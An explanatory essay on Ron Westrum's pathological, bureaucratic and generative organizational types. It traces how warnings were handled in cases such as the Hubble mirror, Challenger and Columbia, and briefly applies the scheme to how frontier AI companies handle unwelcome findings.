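# Westrum's pathological, bureaucratic and generative types of organization, from accident research to AI companies

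## What the three types of organization are

In 1988 the American sociologist Ron Westrum published a scheme that sorts organizations into three types by how they handle information, especially unwelcome information. In a pathological organization the leader's power comes first, and people who bring bad news suffer for it. In a bureaucratic organization rules and departmental territory come first, and bad news tends to stall in official channels. In a generative organization the mission comes first, and people get bad news to whoever can act on it. Safety specialists in aviation, nuclear power and medicine adopted the scheme, and researchers who study software teams later did too.

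One of Westrum's own stories works well as a test case. Westrum (2021), in *Information Flow Cultures*, a conference talk, describes a prototype Redstone rocket that went off course and crashed. Wernher von Braun, who led the program, ran many analyses without finding a cause, and his team faced redesigning the missile from scratch. Then an engineer came to him and said, "I think I did it." He had touched part of a circuit with a screwdriver and got a spark. He had checked the circuit afterwards and it seemed fine. The spark turned out to be the cause, and von Braun sent the engineer a bottle of champagne. (Westrum tells the story to make a point and gives no source for it, so the details may have improved over the years.)

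Suppose the same engineer works in a place where people use a crashed prototype against their rivals. He has seen what happened to the last person who owned up. If he talks, his boss can blame him, and a rival department can use what he said against his boss. He probably keeps quiet, and the team spends a lot of money redesigning a sound missile.

Or suppose the engineer works somewhere calmer, where nobody would shout at him. He fills in a form, which records no fault because the circuit passed its check. The form goes to the office that handles workmanship. A different office is in charge of the redesign, and its procedure for analyzing crashes doesn't allow for an engineer's hunch. Somebody may eventually rule on whether he should have had a screwdriver near the circuit, but the redesign goes ahead here too.

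Westrum would call the organization with the champagne generative, the frightened one pathological and the calm one bureaucratic. The calm one matters most for what follows, because it loses the news as completely as the frightened one, even though nobody in it has behaved badly.

### Culture and information flow

Westrum (2004), in *A typology of organisational cultures*, defines an organization's culture as its patterned way of responding to problems and opportunities, and compares it to a person's personality. The comparison implies that a culture should show in small things as well as large ones. As an example, Westrum cites a study of Italy's regional governments by the political scientist Robert Putnam, which found that the governments that adopted their budgets on time were mostly the same ones that answered their mail promptly.

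Culture in this sense is hard to measure directly. In the 2021 talk, Westrum lists practices, thoughts, feelings and symbols as its ingredients, but he uses the flow of information as his single index. He chose it because failures of information flow figure in many major accidents, and because the way people in an organization treat information tends to go along with how they treat everything else.

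Information flow means getting information from the people who have it to the people who need it. Westrum (2016), in *Getting information flow*, a set of slides for a Canadian transport safety meeting, calls information good if it answers a need the receiver has, arrives while it still matters, and comes in a form the receiver can digest. The slides add that its "bill of lading" should be intact. A bill of lading is the document that travels with a cargo and states what the cargo is, so this seems to mean that information should arrive with its particulars attached. By these criteria, a company can produce many documents and still have poor information flow.

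In Westrum's scheme, a messenger is anyone who brings an organization news it may not want, such as a report of a fault, a risk or a failure. People often become messengers by accident, as the engineer with the screwdriver did.

### The table, row by row

The 2004 paper compares the types in a seven-row table. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment, a survey research program on software teams, now part of Google Cloud) reproduces the table and has turned it into survey questions. DORA softens one word, writing that messengers are "punished" where Westrum wrote "shot".

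| | Pathological | Bureaucratic | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | Power oriented | Rule oriented | Performance oriented |
| Cooperation | Low | Modest | High |
| Messengers | Shot | Neglected | Trained |
| Responsibilities | Shirked | Narrow | Risks are shared |
| Bridging | Discouraged | Tolerated | Encouraged |
| Failure | Leads to scapegoating | Leads to justice | Leads to inquiry |
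| Novelty | Crushed | Leads to problems | Implemented |

Orientation is what people have in mind when they decide what to do with information. Westrum derives it from their leaders' preoccupations. For the generative type, the table lists "performance", but his prose usually uses "mission", by which he means the job the organization exists to do. When leaders are preoccupied with power, as in the pathological type, people treat information as a personal resource to withhold, dole out or use as a weapon. In *Generative Organization*, Westrum (2022) describes the pathological type as a culture that protects its higher members, and recalls a student whose father got sick every day on the drive to his job at a General Motors division.

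The level of cooperation follows fairly directly from this, since people don't give rivals information that could be used against them. The "modest" cooperation in bureaucratic organizations is easy to mistake for something better. Westrum describes pathological organizations as having a lot of open conflict and bureaucratic ones as keeping it down, so a quiet workplace may only be one where departments leave each other alone.

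The row on messengers is the best known. Westrum illustrates the pathological entry with a case from 2003, when the chief actuary of Medicare, the American public health insurance program, produced budget estimates that disturbed the administration. His superior threatened to fire him unless he kept quiet about them. The 2016 slides describe Kunihiko Shimazaki, an expert who warned before the Fukushima disaster that an earthquake could trigger a tsunami perhaps double the height of the seawall. Committees edited his opinion out of their reports. Westrum does not assign this case to a type, but it closely fits the bureaucratic entry, in which messengers are neglected.

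Training messengers, as generative organizations do, takes more than tolerating them. The head of a nuclear power plant once asked Westrum how managers could be sure of hearing "faint signals" of trouble, and Westrum admitted that he did not know. He later answered that workers must feel aligned with management, must have or be able to get the expert knowledge to tell whether something is wrong, and must feel empowered to speak up. A promise not to punish anybody does not give workers that knowledge. Von Braun's engineer had to know that a spark might matter, as well as trust von Braun.

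The row on responsibilities concerns problems that belong to nobody in particular. In the pathological type people dodge them, and in the bureaucratic type people look after only their own function. Westrum's example is a near miss over Iraq in 1992 between American fighter jets and Army helicopters. It came up one night in a bar that Army and Air Force personnel shared, but no one phoned to report it because it was no one's job. In 1994 American jets shot down two Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, and 26 people died. In the generative type "risks are shared", which means somebody in that bar would have seen it as their responsibility to report the near miss.

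Bridging is communication and cooperation across departmental lines, and the same bar shows why it isn't enough for bridging to be "tolerated". The two services were allowed to talk and did, but nobody expected the talk to lead to anything. Westrum makes a similar point about September 11, 2001. In his account, the New York police knew that the north tower was about to collapse, but the warning did not reach the firefighters inside. Standard channels work for standard messages, but in a generative organization, he argues, people would cross departmental lines or use a back channel to get such a warning through.

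In a bureaucratic organization, "failure leads to justice", which is better than scapegoating, because a scapegoat need not have done anything wrong and is blamed to protect somebody else. In a differently worded version of the table, summarized by the writer Gene Kim and published by IT Revolution (2021), a publisher of books on managing technology, people regard the bureaucratic organization as "just and merciful". The weakness of this approach is that people ask who broke which rule and what that person deserves, then close the case once a fair hearing has settled it. The Redstone engineer might be mildly reprimanded, or acquitted because he did check the circuit. Either way, nobody learns from the verdict whether other tools near other circuits could bring down the next rocket.

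Inquiry begins with that last question and looks for the basic problem in the system, so Westrum assigns it to the generative type. Justice and inquiry do not exclude each other, since his 2016 slides list "a just culture rather than a punitive one" among the things that help information flow. The row is therefore best read as showing where the response to a failure stops. Westrum also sorts reactions to signs of trouble into six kinds, from suppression to inquiry.

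Novelty belongs in a table about bad news because a new idea is also information that nobody asked for. If it threatens a leader's standing, the leader crushes it, and if it upsets rules and departmental boundaries, it "leads to problems". Westrum's favorite illustration is John Houbolt, a scientist in the American space program who believed that the way to reach the moon was to leave one craft in lunar orbit and send down a separate lander. The idea had little support at first, and von Braun favored one enormous rocket. Houbolt went over his superiors' heads and wrote to a senior NASA official, and the agency eventually went to the moon his way. Westrum takes this as a sign of generative culture, because generative organizations often have a messenger who can go around the formal bureaucracy. The example is less clear-cut than he makes it, however. One could as easily say that an organization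 in which a good idea has to go around the bureaucracy is at least partly bureaucratic. The types are tendencies, and one agency can show two of them in the same episode.

### How much the scheme claims

Westrum limits the scope of his scheme more carefully than some who have borrowed the table. He writes that it captures only a portion of organizational culture and does not cover matters such as training, structure and styles of problem solving. It also does not directly measure safety culture, though he thinks the two are strongly related. The definitions would allow a company to welcome new ideas and still fire messengers, so the claim that the seven rows go together is a hypothesis, which he bases on what he calls considerable observation and study.

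Westrum distinguishes bureaucratic culture from bureaucracies as such, so an organization with many forms and procedures does not automatically belong to the bureaucratic type. His impression is that bureaucratic culture is a kind of default in the middle of the distribution, where organizations settle when competing interests compromise.

Westrum says the link between an organization's type and its performance is statistical, not deterministic. Many effective organizations are not generative and succeed for other reasons; his examples are a charismatic leader and "a brilliant algorithm". Success is therefore weak evidence of good information flow, and a company with a strong enough product can handle bad news poorly for a long time and still succeed.

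Westrum's most important qualification is that information flow helps an organization achieve its goals, whatever they are, and safety "may or may not be the paramount value". He still expects generative organizations to be safer on the whole, because the conditions that let information move also favor cooperation and creativity. But this is a generalization and may not hold for a particular organization. At a company whose mission is to ship a product first, every tester's finding could reach the right person within an hour, and managers could use the findings to ship sooner.

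### Bad news at a company that builds AI

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Its staff learn things about a model before anyone outside can. A tester may find that the model can help someone break into computer systems, that a simple trick gets past a safeguard, or that the test used to clear the previous model was flawed. Such findings tend to come up shortly before a release, when they are least welcome and rivals are preparing releases too. If a finding doesn't get from the tester to the person who can delay the launch, outsiders are unlikely to be able to supply it.

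Companies in this position also have reasons to restrict information, since they can lose their lead if a training method leaks to a competitor. Managers may therefore turn to compartmentalization, which limits information within an organization to those judged to need it for their work. Somebody has to decide in advance who those people are, and can only provide for foreseeable needs. People in Westrum's generative organization also share information according to need, but they ask "who needs the information now?" and whoever has the news decides. That person may be the only one able to see that a stranger three departments away needs it.

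A company could in principle hide its work from rivals and still let its own staff talk freely with one another. Westrum's definitions leave open whether companies this competitive and secretive can have generative information flow in practice, and how outsiders could tell.

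## How the idea arose from the study of ignored warnings, 1982 to 2003

In the 1970s, before he turned to organizations, Westrum studied how scientists respond to reports of things they think do not exist, starting with UFOs and sea serpents. Nobody could prove the scientists wrong about those, so he looked for a case with a known answer. He chose meteorites, which most European scholars of the eighteenth century refused to believe in.

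*Science and Social Intelligence about Anomalies* (Westrum, 1978) focuses more on how reports of falling stones traveled than on the physics. The French Academy of Sciences formally rejected three meteoritic stones in 1772, and scholars generally accepted meteorites only after 1803. The people who saw stones fall were mostly peasants and farm workers, who typically took the stone to a priest, a nobleman or an official. The section *The Social Transmission of Data* describes a case from 1755, when five Calabrian shepherds saw a stone fall. The Prince of Tarsia sent the stone with an affidavit to his friend the abbé Domenico Tata, who put it in a public library, where it eventually disappeared.

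In 1759 John Pringle, later president of the Royal Society of London, announced that meteors never reach the ground. He had read every account he could find and seen no well-attested case, and he argued that if meteors did fall, evidence too strong to doubt would have appeared long ago. About forty years earlier, the Royal Society's journal had printed a report of a meteor striking the earth in Jamaica.

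In *Savants and Social Intelligence*, another section of the paper, Westrum finds two mistakes in this kind of reasoning. The "fallacy of complete reporting" is to assume that if something happened, people would have reported it. The "fallacy of centrality" is to assume that if people had reported it, you would have heard. Charles Blagden made the second mistake in 1784, when he rejected the idea that meteors were bodies circling the earth because some of them would surely have fallen. He didn't know that some stones had fallen quite recently.

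The fallacy of centrality is hard to correct because it helps produce the silence it relies on. An expert who has heard nothing disbelieves the first report. The witness looks foolish, the next witness keeps quiet, and the expert still hears nothing. When the German physicist Ernst Chladni argued in 1794 that meteorites were real, he would not print the names of physicists who agreed with him, for fear of harming their reputations. As a result, anyone who privately agreed could think he was almost alone.

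Westrum thinks the scholars' presumption was reasonable rather than arrogant, since they probably would have heard about less peculiar events. They also had reason to be suspicious, because many of the "thunderstones" people collected were not meteorites. A lack of reports is evidence against something only to the extent that reports would have got through, which depends partly on how people treat those who report. This argument doesn't show which of today's strange reports are true.

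In 1982 Westrum wrote about "hidden events", which are so implausible that witnesses hesitate to report them because they expect not to be believed. His most serious example is child abuse. Science Frontiers' *Blinded By The Night* (1985), a summary of one of his later articles, lists battered children and falling stones among the facts that scientists first rejected and later accepted. Doctors had been treating the children's injuries all along. But a doctor who suspected the parents had to believe something his colleagues found almost unthinkable, and he could tell himself that pediatricians would know if parents did this.

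In 1962 the pediatrician C. Henry Kempe and four colleagues published a survey of hospitals on child abuse. Seventy-one hospitals reported 302 cases in a single year, and 33 of the children had died. The average was about four cases per hospital, few enough that a doctor could mistake his own cases for oddities.

### From scholars to organizations

An organization, unlike the network that carried stones from shepherds to academies, has people in charge who influence whether a report is passed on and what happens to whoever brings it. So one can ask why some organizations hear unwelcome news sooner than others. Westrum's answer was his scheme of three types, which he presented at a World Bank symposium on safety control and risk management in 1988, in a paper called "Organizational and Interorganizational Thought".

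The two fallacies apply easily to organizations. A manager who concludes from a lack of complaints that there is no problem is reasoning as Pringle did. In his 2016 slides, Westrum gives the example of Jimmy Savile, a British television celebrity who abused hundreds of women and children. Lower-level hospital staff often knew, and so did people in the BBC's studios, but top management continued to believe in him.

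Complete paperwork can mislead a manager as badly as silence. The slides also describe a field study by professors at the Army War College, who found that the US Army required more training than there was time for. Commanders could not change the requirements, so they did part of the training and falsely reported to headquarters that they had done all of it.

In 1993 Westrum published a chapter called "Cultures with Requisite Imagination", in which he applied the argument to engineering. He wrote that any large system has serious problems early in its development. Some organizations notice them quickly and work on them, while others hide them, avoid them or only partly solve them. He wanted to know why organizations differ in this way, and he drew on engineering examples from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. His citations include works on the Crystal Palace, British naval gunnery,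 heart valves linked to deaths, the space shuttle Challenger and the Hubble Space Telescope.

If every new system has serious problems, a long list of known faults may be a good sign, and a short one may mean that people aren't reporting them. A weakness of arguing from famous failures, though, is that we remember the warnings that turned out to be right, while a manager at the time also has to deal with the ones that come to nothing.

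### The Hubble mirror

In Westrum's brief account of the Hubble failure, technicians made changes they had not cleared with the engineers. An investigation board under Lew Allen, director of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gave a fuller account in NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990). Signs of the problem had appeared several times but were not reported outside one division of one company.

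The Perkin-Elmer Corporation finished polishing Hubble's main mirror, a glass disc 2.4 meters across, in Danbury, Connecticut, in 1981. Opticians test such a mirror by bouncing light off it through a null corrector, a device that makes a correctly shaped mirror look like part of a sphere. They polish wherever the light pattern shows an error, then test again. Perkin-Elmer's null corrector contained two small mirrors and a lens, and the distances between them had to be right to about a hundredth of a millimeter. An error in those distances would lead the opticians to polish the main mirror accurately into the wrong shape.

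The lens ended up 1.3 millimeters out of place. Technicians set its position with a metal rod, by reflecting a beam of light off the rod's polished end. Over that end they had fitted a cap with a small hole for the beam, and some of the cap's nonreflecting coating had broken away beside the hole. The board concluded that the beam had most likely bounced off the cap instead of the rod. (It had to reconstruct this in the laboratory, because the records were missing, and it found the mistake easy to make.)

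The technicians then could not move the lens to the position given by the faulty measurement, because the adjusting screws had run out of travel. They inserted spacers to gain more room. A precision instrument that doesn't fit together as designed is a fairly clear sign of a problem, and the board thought that the misfit should have led to a formal review.

Who knew about the spacers is less clear than Westrum's version suggests. The board found no paperwork on them, but a NASA representative recalled approving a review, so someone at NASA may have known of the change without seeing what it meant. The scientists who had designed the instrument were not following its use. Quality inspectors from NASA and Perkin-Elmer did not know that anyone was assembling it. The work took place in a room with a cipher lock, and only measurement engineers from another Perkin-Elmer site could enter.

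Two other instruments then showed the error. One imitated a perfect mirror and should have produced a clean pattern, but the pattern was distorted every time. The other, a null corrector made only of lenses, showed that the finished mirror had the wrong shape. The staff blamed the instruments. They regarded the main null corrector as "certified" and the other two instruments as "uncertified", though the board found no definition of those terms and no record of any certification. The two "uncertified" instruments were easily accurate enough to detect an error of this size. The staff reasoned that their best instrument would have shown any error in the mirror, much as Pringle had reasoned about himself.

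Some people in the division remained deeply worried. Their concerns reached the head of measurement and the division manager, but the board found no sign that anyone formally raised them outside the division. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the project, apparently preferred to settle issues at the lowest possible level and took problems that surfaced at reviews as a sign of bad management. Under that policy, a division manager who passed the worry upward would have made himself look like a bad manager.

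Money and rivalry made things worse. Costs had risen several-fold, the program was threatened with cancellation, and after the polishing the team moved to other work before finishing its last review of the data. Eastman Kodak had made a backup mirror for the project using different tests, and the board had good reason to believe its shape was right. Comparing the two mirrors could have exposed the error, but the companies were competitors and shared little information.

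NASA launched the Hubble telescope in April 1990 and found the flaw in its optics within two months. Hubble was supposed to concentrate 70 percent of a star's light within a radius of 0.1 arcsecond, but it needed a radius of 0.7 arcsecond to capture that much. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the flaw threatened as many as half of the planned experiments and observations. Astronauts fitted corrective optics in December 1993.

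This looks mostly like Westrum's bureaucratic type. As far as the report shows, nobody punished the worried staff, and their managers listened to them. The board admits it judged with hindsight, and each decision to discount a reading probably seemed sensible at the time.

### Requisite imagination

The table of three types mainly describes what happens after somebody notices something. Requisite imagination is the ability to imagine how and why things might go wrong, and to probe for problems beforehand. Westrum and A. Adamski wrote a chapter on it, subtitled "the fine art of anticipating what might go wrong", in a 2003 handbook for people who design tasks.

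In his 2021 talk Westrum illustrates it with William LeMessurier, the structural engineer of the Citicorp tower in New York. In 1978 a student phoned to ask whether the building was stable. LeMessurier said it was, then wondered whether the builders had followed his design. He found that they had bolted joints he had meant them to weld (Westrum says they used rivets). Westrum says that a strong enough wind from the wrong angle could have brought the tower down, and that such a wind came about every 16 years. For months, contractors welded the joints at night after the office workers had gone home.

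Westrum writes that the newspapers held the news until the repairs were done, but the public learned of the repairs only in 1995, from an article in *The New Yorker*. Although LeMessurier had the imagination to look for the fault, people went on working in the tower without knowing about it.

The Hubble telescope shows how designers could turn the same habit into a procedure. They would start by finding the step where a mistake would ruin the whole project. On Hubble that step was easy to find, because NASA had accepted a plan in which the mirror's shape depended on one instrument.

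The next step is to list the ways in which that instrument could be wrong. The board suggests fault-tree analysis, which means working backward from a failure to its possible causes. When the board did this in 1990, it found three candidates: someone had put the lens in backward, someone had used the wrong glass, or the spacing was off. It considered the third highly unlikely, given how carefully the technicians were supposed to have set the distances, but checked it anyway and found that it was the cause. Perkin-Elmer's designers already knew enough in 1981 to make the same list.

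The next step is to test for each possibility, and the test can be crude. A full test of the telescope would have cost about as much as its optical assembly, and the project's managers, who were thinking about tiny errors, believed that anything less exact would be meaningless. But a much cheaper test would have caught a large error, and some of the optical scientists knew that other telescopes of this design had suffered from the same flaw. Late in the project an advisory group recommended simple checks for gross error, but management did not act on the advice.

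### Who can see a faint signal

Managers can find only some problems by probing, and they depend on people lower down to report the rest. Westrum's three conditions for hearing faint signals (alignment, expertise and empowerment) help explain what went wrong at Perkin-Elmer. The quality inspectors lacked expertise, since they were not optics specialists and could not have read the light patterns. The worried staff in the locked division could read them but had no way to take the matter past their own manager. An organization that had fixed only one of these problems would still have launched the bad mirror.

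When the third condition is missing, people may have to risk their jobs to get a known defect fixed, as Colonel Jack Broughton did when he commanded a US Air Force squadron. The ejection seat of the F-106 fighter had killed 13 pilots, and he wanted to ground the plane. He told a three-star general that his squadron would not fly unless the general took personal responsibility for the next death. The general gave in, and the Air Force changed the seat.

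Information can also go unshared when everyone is competent and nobody is afraid. Gerold Stasser, a social psychologist at Miami University in Ohio, ran experiments on what he called hidden profiles, in which each member of a group knows some facts that everyone knows and some that nobody else does. Suppose three people must choose between two designs. Design A has three advantages, and each person knows a different one. Design B has two advantages, and all three people know both. Each person arrives preferring B by two advantages to one, although the group's combined knowledge favors A by three to two. Groups like this tend to discuss the facts they share and leave out the others, so they are likely to choose B.

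Westrum thinks organizations do the same with what is unusual or problematic. This goes well beyond the experiments, since organizations have bosses, careers and years of history that laboratory groups lack. But the finding complicates his scheme, because a friendly and trusting team can fail in this way too. Permission to speak won't help much if people don't realize that they are the only ones who know something, so somebody has to ask them.

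The discovery of the ozone hole, as Westrum tells it, combines several of these failures. A British team in Antarctica measured thinning ozone, but an American satellite with a sensor made for the purpose seemed to show no thinning. The British doubted their own instruments because the Americans were better equipped, and they withheld their data for three years to avoid looking stupid. The satellite had worked properly, but a computer on the ground had edited out its low readings.

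### Aviation

People in aviation safety readily adopted the scheme. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, printed a version in its safety management manual, renaming the pathological type "poor" and the generative type "positive". Westrum worked as a consultant to NASA, and *Resilience Engineering*, a book on safety in complex systems, lists his chapter with Adamski in its bibliography. The scheme's adoption suggests that people in aviation recognized the behavior it described, but is not evidence that the types predict accidents.

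Safety information in aviation also has to pass between organizations, which the table does not cover. In 1994 an ATR-72 airliner crashed at Roselawn, Indiana. According to Westrum, the manufacturer already knew about the instability that caused the crash, because a smaller ATR had crashed from the same problem, but it had kept the cause out of the report on that earlier accident. Even an airline whose staff shared information well could not have passed on what the manufacturer had never told it.

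## How warnings were received at NASA before the Challenger and Columbia accidents

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, and Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth on February 1, 2003. All seven people aboard each shuttle died. Both times, engineers had noticed the problem that destroyed the shuttle and had tried to get managers to act on it. The official inquiries collected enough testimony to trace each warning from person to person, which is rarely possible with Westrum's own brief examples.

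### Challenger's seals

Each of the shuttle's two boosters was a stack of segments full of solid fuel. At every joint between segments, a pair of rubber O-rings kept the burning gas inside. Pressure at ignition bent the joint open slightly, and the rings had to spring out to fill the gap within a fraction of a second.

The Rogers Commission found in its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had a year's warning that cold might slow the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints. In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its seals at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch yet, and hot gas got past the first ring in four of the joints. Thiokol then ran bench tests on the rubber. At 100°F a ring stayed in contact with the metal as the gap opened, and at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F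 it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. In June the company took apart a nozzle joint from another booster and found that the first ring had never sealed and that gas had begun to erode the second.

On July 31, 1985, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, about O-ring erosion found in a booster's nozzle joint. He warned that if the same thing happened in a joint between booster segments, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held, and failure would mean "loss of human life". He asked for a team to work on the problem. A task force of engineers from Thiokol and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center ran tests that year. Some of its members grew frustrated, and it did not report to the shuttle program manager.

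Marshall, which also managed Hubble, ran the booster project. Because of the June discovery, the project's manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed a launch constraint, which required the problem to be discussed before every flight. He then waived the constraint for each of the six flights before the Challenger accident. NASA's rules required him to report constraints to the program manager, Arnold Aldrich, but neither Aldrich nor Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at headquarters, knew of this one. Headquarters did hear about the seals that August, in a briefing that bypassed Aldrich. The briefers called the lack of a good second seal "most critical" but concluded that it was safe to keep flying.

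That conclusion depended partly on a leak check, in which technicians pumped air into the joint before flight. People at both Thiokol and NASA knew that the air could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and that hot gas came through these holes. As they raised the test pressure on the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damaged nozzle rings rose from 12 percent to 56 percent and then to 88 percent.

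### The night before the launch

The forecast for the morning of January 28 was about 26°F. Boisjoly had inspected the sooty joints from the cold flight, and he recalls in *Telecon Meeting* that the memory drove his "whole being" that day. He and his colleagues convinced Lund, and in a teleconference that began at 8:45 p.m., Lund told NASA that Thiokol recommended against launching with the seals below 53°F.

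George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, one that might force NASA to wait until April. NASA wanted the engineers to quantify their concern. Boisjoly had to say that he couldn't, though he had been trying since October to get the data he needed. Somebody pointed out that another booster had leaked soot at 75°F, which seemed to show that temperature didn't matter.

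The evidence linking cold to seal damage was stronger than either side realized. According to the commission's list of earlier flights, all four launches with seals below 65°F had damage to at least one ring. Of the 19 warmer flights whose boosters NASA recovered, nine had none. Thiokol's charts showed the history of the damage, but nobody compared it with the undamaged warm flights. The information was available, but not in a form the listeners could use, and a usable form is one of Westrum's criteria for good information flow.

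Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took thirty. Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, who supervised work on the booster cases, kept objecting. Thompson sketched the joint for the managers again and stopped when he saw he wasn't getting through. Boisjoly tried showing them photographs and also gave up. Then Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers decided to recommend launching.

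Lund later explained that he had always had to show Marshall that a booster was ready to fly. That night he tried instead to prove that it would fail, and he couldn't. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, told Boisjoly that nobody could have proved it, since five of the joints held even in that cold.

When Thiokol came back on the line, Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone disagreed, and no one answered.

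| Person | Position | What he knew before the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Boisjoly and Thompson | Engineers, Thiokol | Both opposed the launch until the managers overruled them |
| Allan McDonald | Thiokol's representative at the launch site | He knew that Thiokol had reversed itself, and he went on arguing for a delay |
| Mulloy and Reinartz | Managers, Marshall | They knew of the first recommendation and the reversal |
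| William Lucas | Director, Marshall | He knew that some people at Thiokol had at first opposed the launch, and believed the matter closed |
| Aldrich | Shuttle program manager | He did not know of the objection |
| Moore | Head of space flight, headquarters | He did not know of the objection |
| Gene Thomas | Launch director | He did not know of the objection |

Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Aldrich at about 11:30 that night and told him that rough seas might keep ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but they did not mention the seals. Mulloy testified that the seals were an issue for his own level of management, which had resolved it. Lucas, asked why he had told neither Aldrich nor Moore, answered, "That is not the reporting channel." Thomas told the commission that he would not have launched if he had known about the concern over the seals. Nobody had thought to invite a safety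 engineer to the teleconference.

### What happened to the engineers who testified

According to the Online Ethics Center's profiles of the people involved, McDonald alerted the commission to the teleconference. In February 1986, he and three other Thiokol engineers described it in public testimony, which the Los Angeles Times called emotional in *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*.

Thiokol then demoted McDonald and limited Boisjoly's contact with NASA. When this came out in May, William Rogers, the commission's chairman, rebuked the company, and members of Congress threatened its contracts. Thiokol put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint. Boisjoly left the company, and in 1988 the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him an award for what he had done.

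Boisjoly's treatment complicates the row on messengers in Westrum's table. Before the launch, his managers let him talk and then ignored him, as the bureaucratic type does with messengers. He was punished only after he took the news outside the company.

### Columbia's foam

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch on January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day, but the film did not show whether it had damaged the wing. Military satellites and telescopes could photograph the shuttle in orbit, so the engineers asked for pictures. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced three requests.

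On the second day of Columbia's flight, Bob Page, who led the group that studied launch film, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at the launch site, for images of the shuttle in orbit. Hale agreed to look into it and later called the Defense Department. Bob White, a manager at a contractor, made a similar request to Lambert Austin, an engineering manager in Houston, who also called the military.

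On January 22, Linda Ham, who chaired the team of managers responsible for the mission, learned that somebody was seeking pictures. She asked other managers whether anyone had a formal requirement for them. None knew of one, and she had the effort called off. A NASA official then thanked the military for its help and explained that such requests should come through official channels.

Rodney Rocha, who co-led the team of engineers assessing the damage, made the other request. He e-mailed his own engineering managers, asking, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" He was told that the program did not want the pictures. Rocha wrote an angry reply, calling the decision close to irresponsible, and showed it to a colleague, but he never sent it. He later told the board that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command.

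The board found that managers wanted proof that the pictures were necessary, which the engineers could not provide without the pictures. Because Rocha had gone through his engineering department, managers also thought the pictures were something engineers would like to have, not something the flight needed. Ham had said in a meeting that there was not much they could do about damage anyway. The board disagreed, concluding that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but might have worked if managers had learned of the hole early enough.

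In a chapter comparing the two accidents, the board argued that NASA's organization had contributed to both as much as the failed seal and the foam had. It traced the pressure on managers to budget and schedule decisions by headquarters, Congress and the White House. It also found the same habits at lower levels before both accidents. Aldrich had told the earlier commission that Marshall did not class O-ring damage as an anomaly, so he received no flight-by-flight reports of it. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank as in the Columbia accident struck a booster, and managers decided not to class that as an anomaly either.

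### Which type was NASA?

In his 2004 paper, Westrum calls the fumbling over Columbia "bureaucracy at its worst". He writes that managers who thought they could do nothing for a damaged shuttle made little effort to get photographs, and "even interfered with those who were desperately seeking them". This interference seems worse than bureaucratic, since Westrum treats suppressing a warning as a mark of the pathological type.

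Two people coding the Columbia case from the board's report, using only the seven rows of the table, could reach different results depending on whether they went by what people did or why they did it. A coder who went by actions would write "shot" for messengers and "discouraged" for bridging, because managers stopped a request that was already under way and an engineer was too wary of his superiors to send an e-mail. A coder who went by reasons would write "neglected" and "tolerated", because Ham was looking for a formal requirement and nobody stood to gain from hiding the damage.

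The second coder has the better case, because Westrum defines the types by what preoccupies the leaders, and the board documented a preoccupation with channels and schedule. The board found nothing like the use of information as a weapon against rivals. The two coders would probably agree that the organization as a whole was bureaucratic, because many other rows fit that type. They might well disagree about the messengers, which is a problem because the scheme's best-known claim is about how organizations treat messengers. The table has no rule for whether to code an act or its motive, and motives are usually harder to establish.

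Coders would also disagree about Challenger if they covered different periods. They would find that messengers were neglected up to the launch, but a coder who read on to May 1986 would find that messengers were punished.

### Vaughan's account

The Rogers Commission blamed managers who knew, or should have known, that the joints were dangerous and who failed to tell their superiors. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, notes that this interpretation has dominated discussion of the Challenger accident. The interpretation also fits Westrum's scheme, because it holds that the information existed and people blocked it.

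The sociologist Diane Vaughan reached a different conclusion in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that managers had followed the safety rules and sincerely believed, on the eve of the launch, that the seals were an acceptable risk. She had expected to find that they broke the rules under pressure to launch. *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, Aerossurance's review of the teleconference for safety professionals, relies largely on her conclusions.

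Vaughan calls the process the normalization of deviance. The designers had expected no damage to the rings. When damage appeared, the engineers investigated it, found an explanation, calculated a margin of safety and formally accepted the risk. The shuttle then flew and came back. Damage that had been a deviation was now within experience, so the next instance was less alarming.

The commission's published record fits this well. After a flight in early 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and its tests showed that a ring would still seal after losing 0.095 inches. The engineers concluded that some damage was acceptable. In 1985 they found a ring that had lost 0.171 inches, far more than the model allowed. They decided that this ring had been faulty from the start and that the old leak check had missed it, and they raised the pressure of the check.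 Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, told Mulloy that if the analysis had failed for one joint, he ought to have suspected it for the others. That seems right, but each step was supported by tests and formally approved, and the engineers had taken part in most of these steps. Boisjoly himself told the commission that he had been comfortable flying under normal conditions.

Her other main idea is structural secrecy, in which an organization's ordinary structure keeps people from knowing things even when nobody is hiding them. Specialists don't fully understand one another's work, and reports get shorter as they go up the hierarchy. On February 8, 1985, Thiokol gave Marshall its most detailed analysis yet of the seals and named low temperature as a factor for the first time. Two weeks later, the top-level review of the same flight mentioned the seal damage only once, calling it "acceptable",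 and didn't mention temperature. Whoever shortened the presentation may not have meant to conceal anything, since a review of an entire shuttle can't include every chart.

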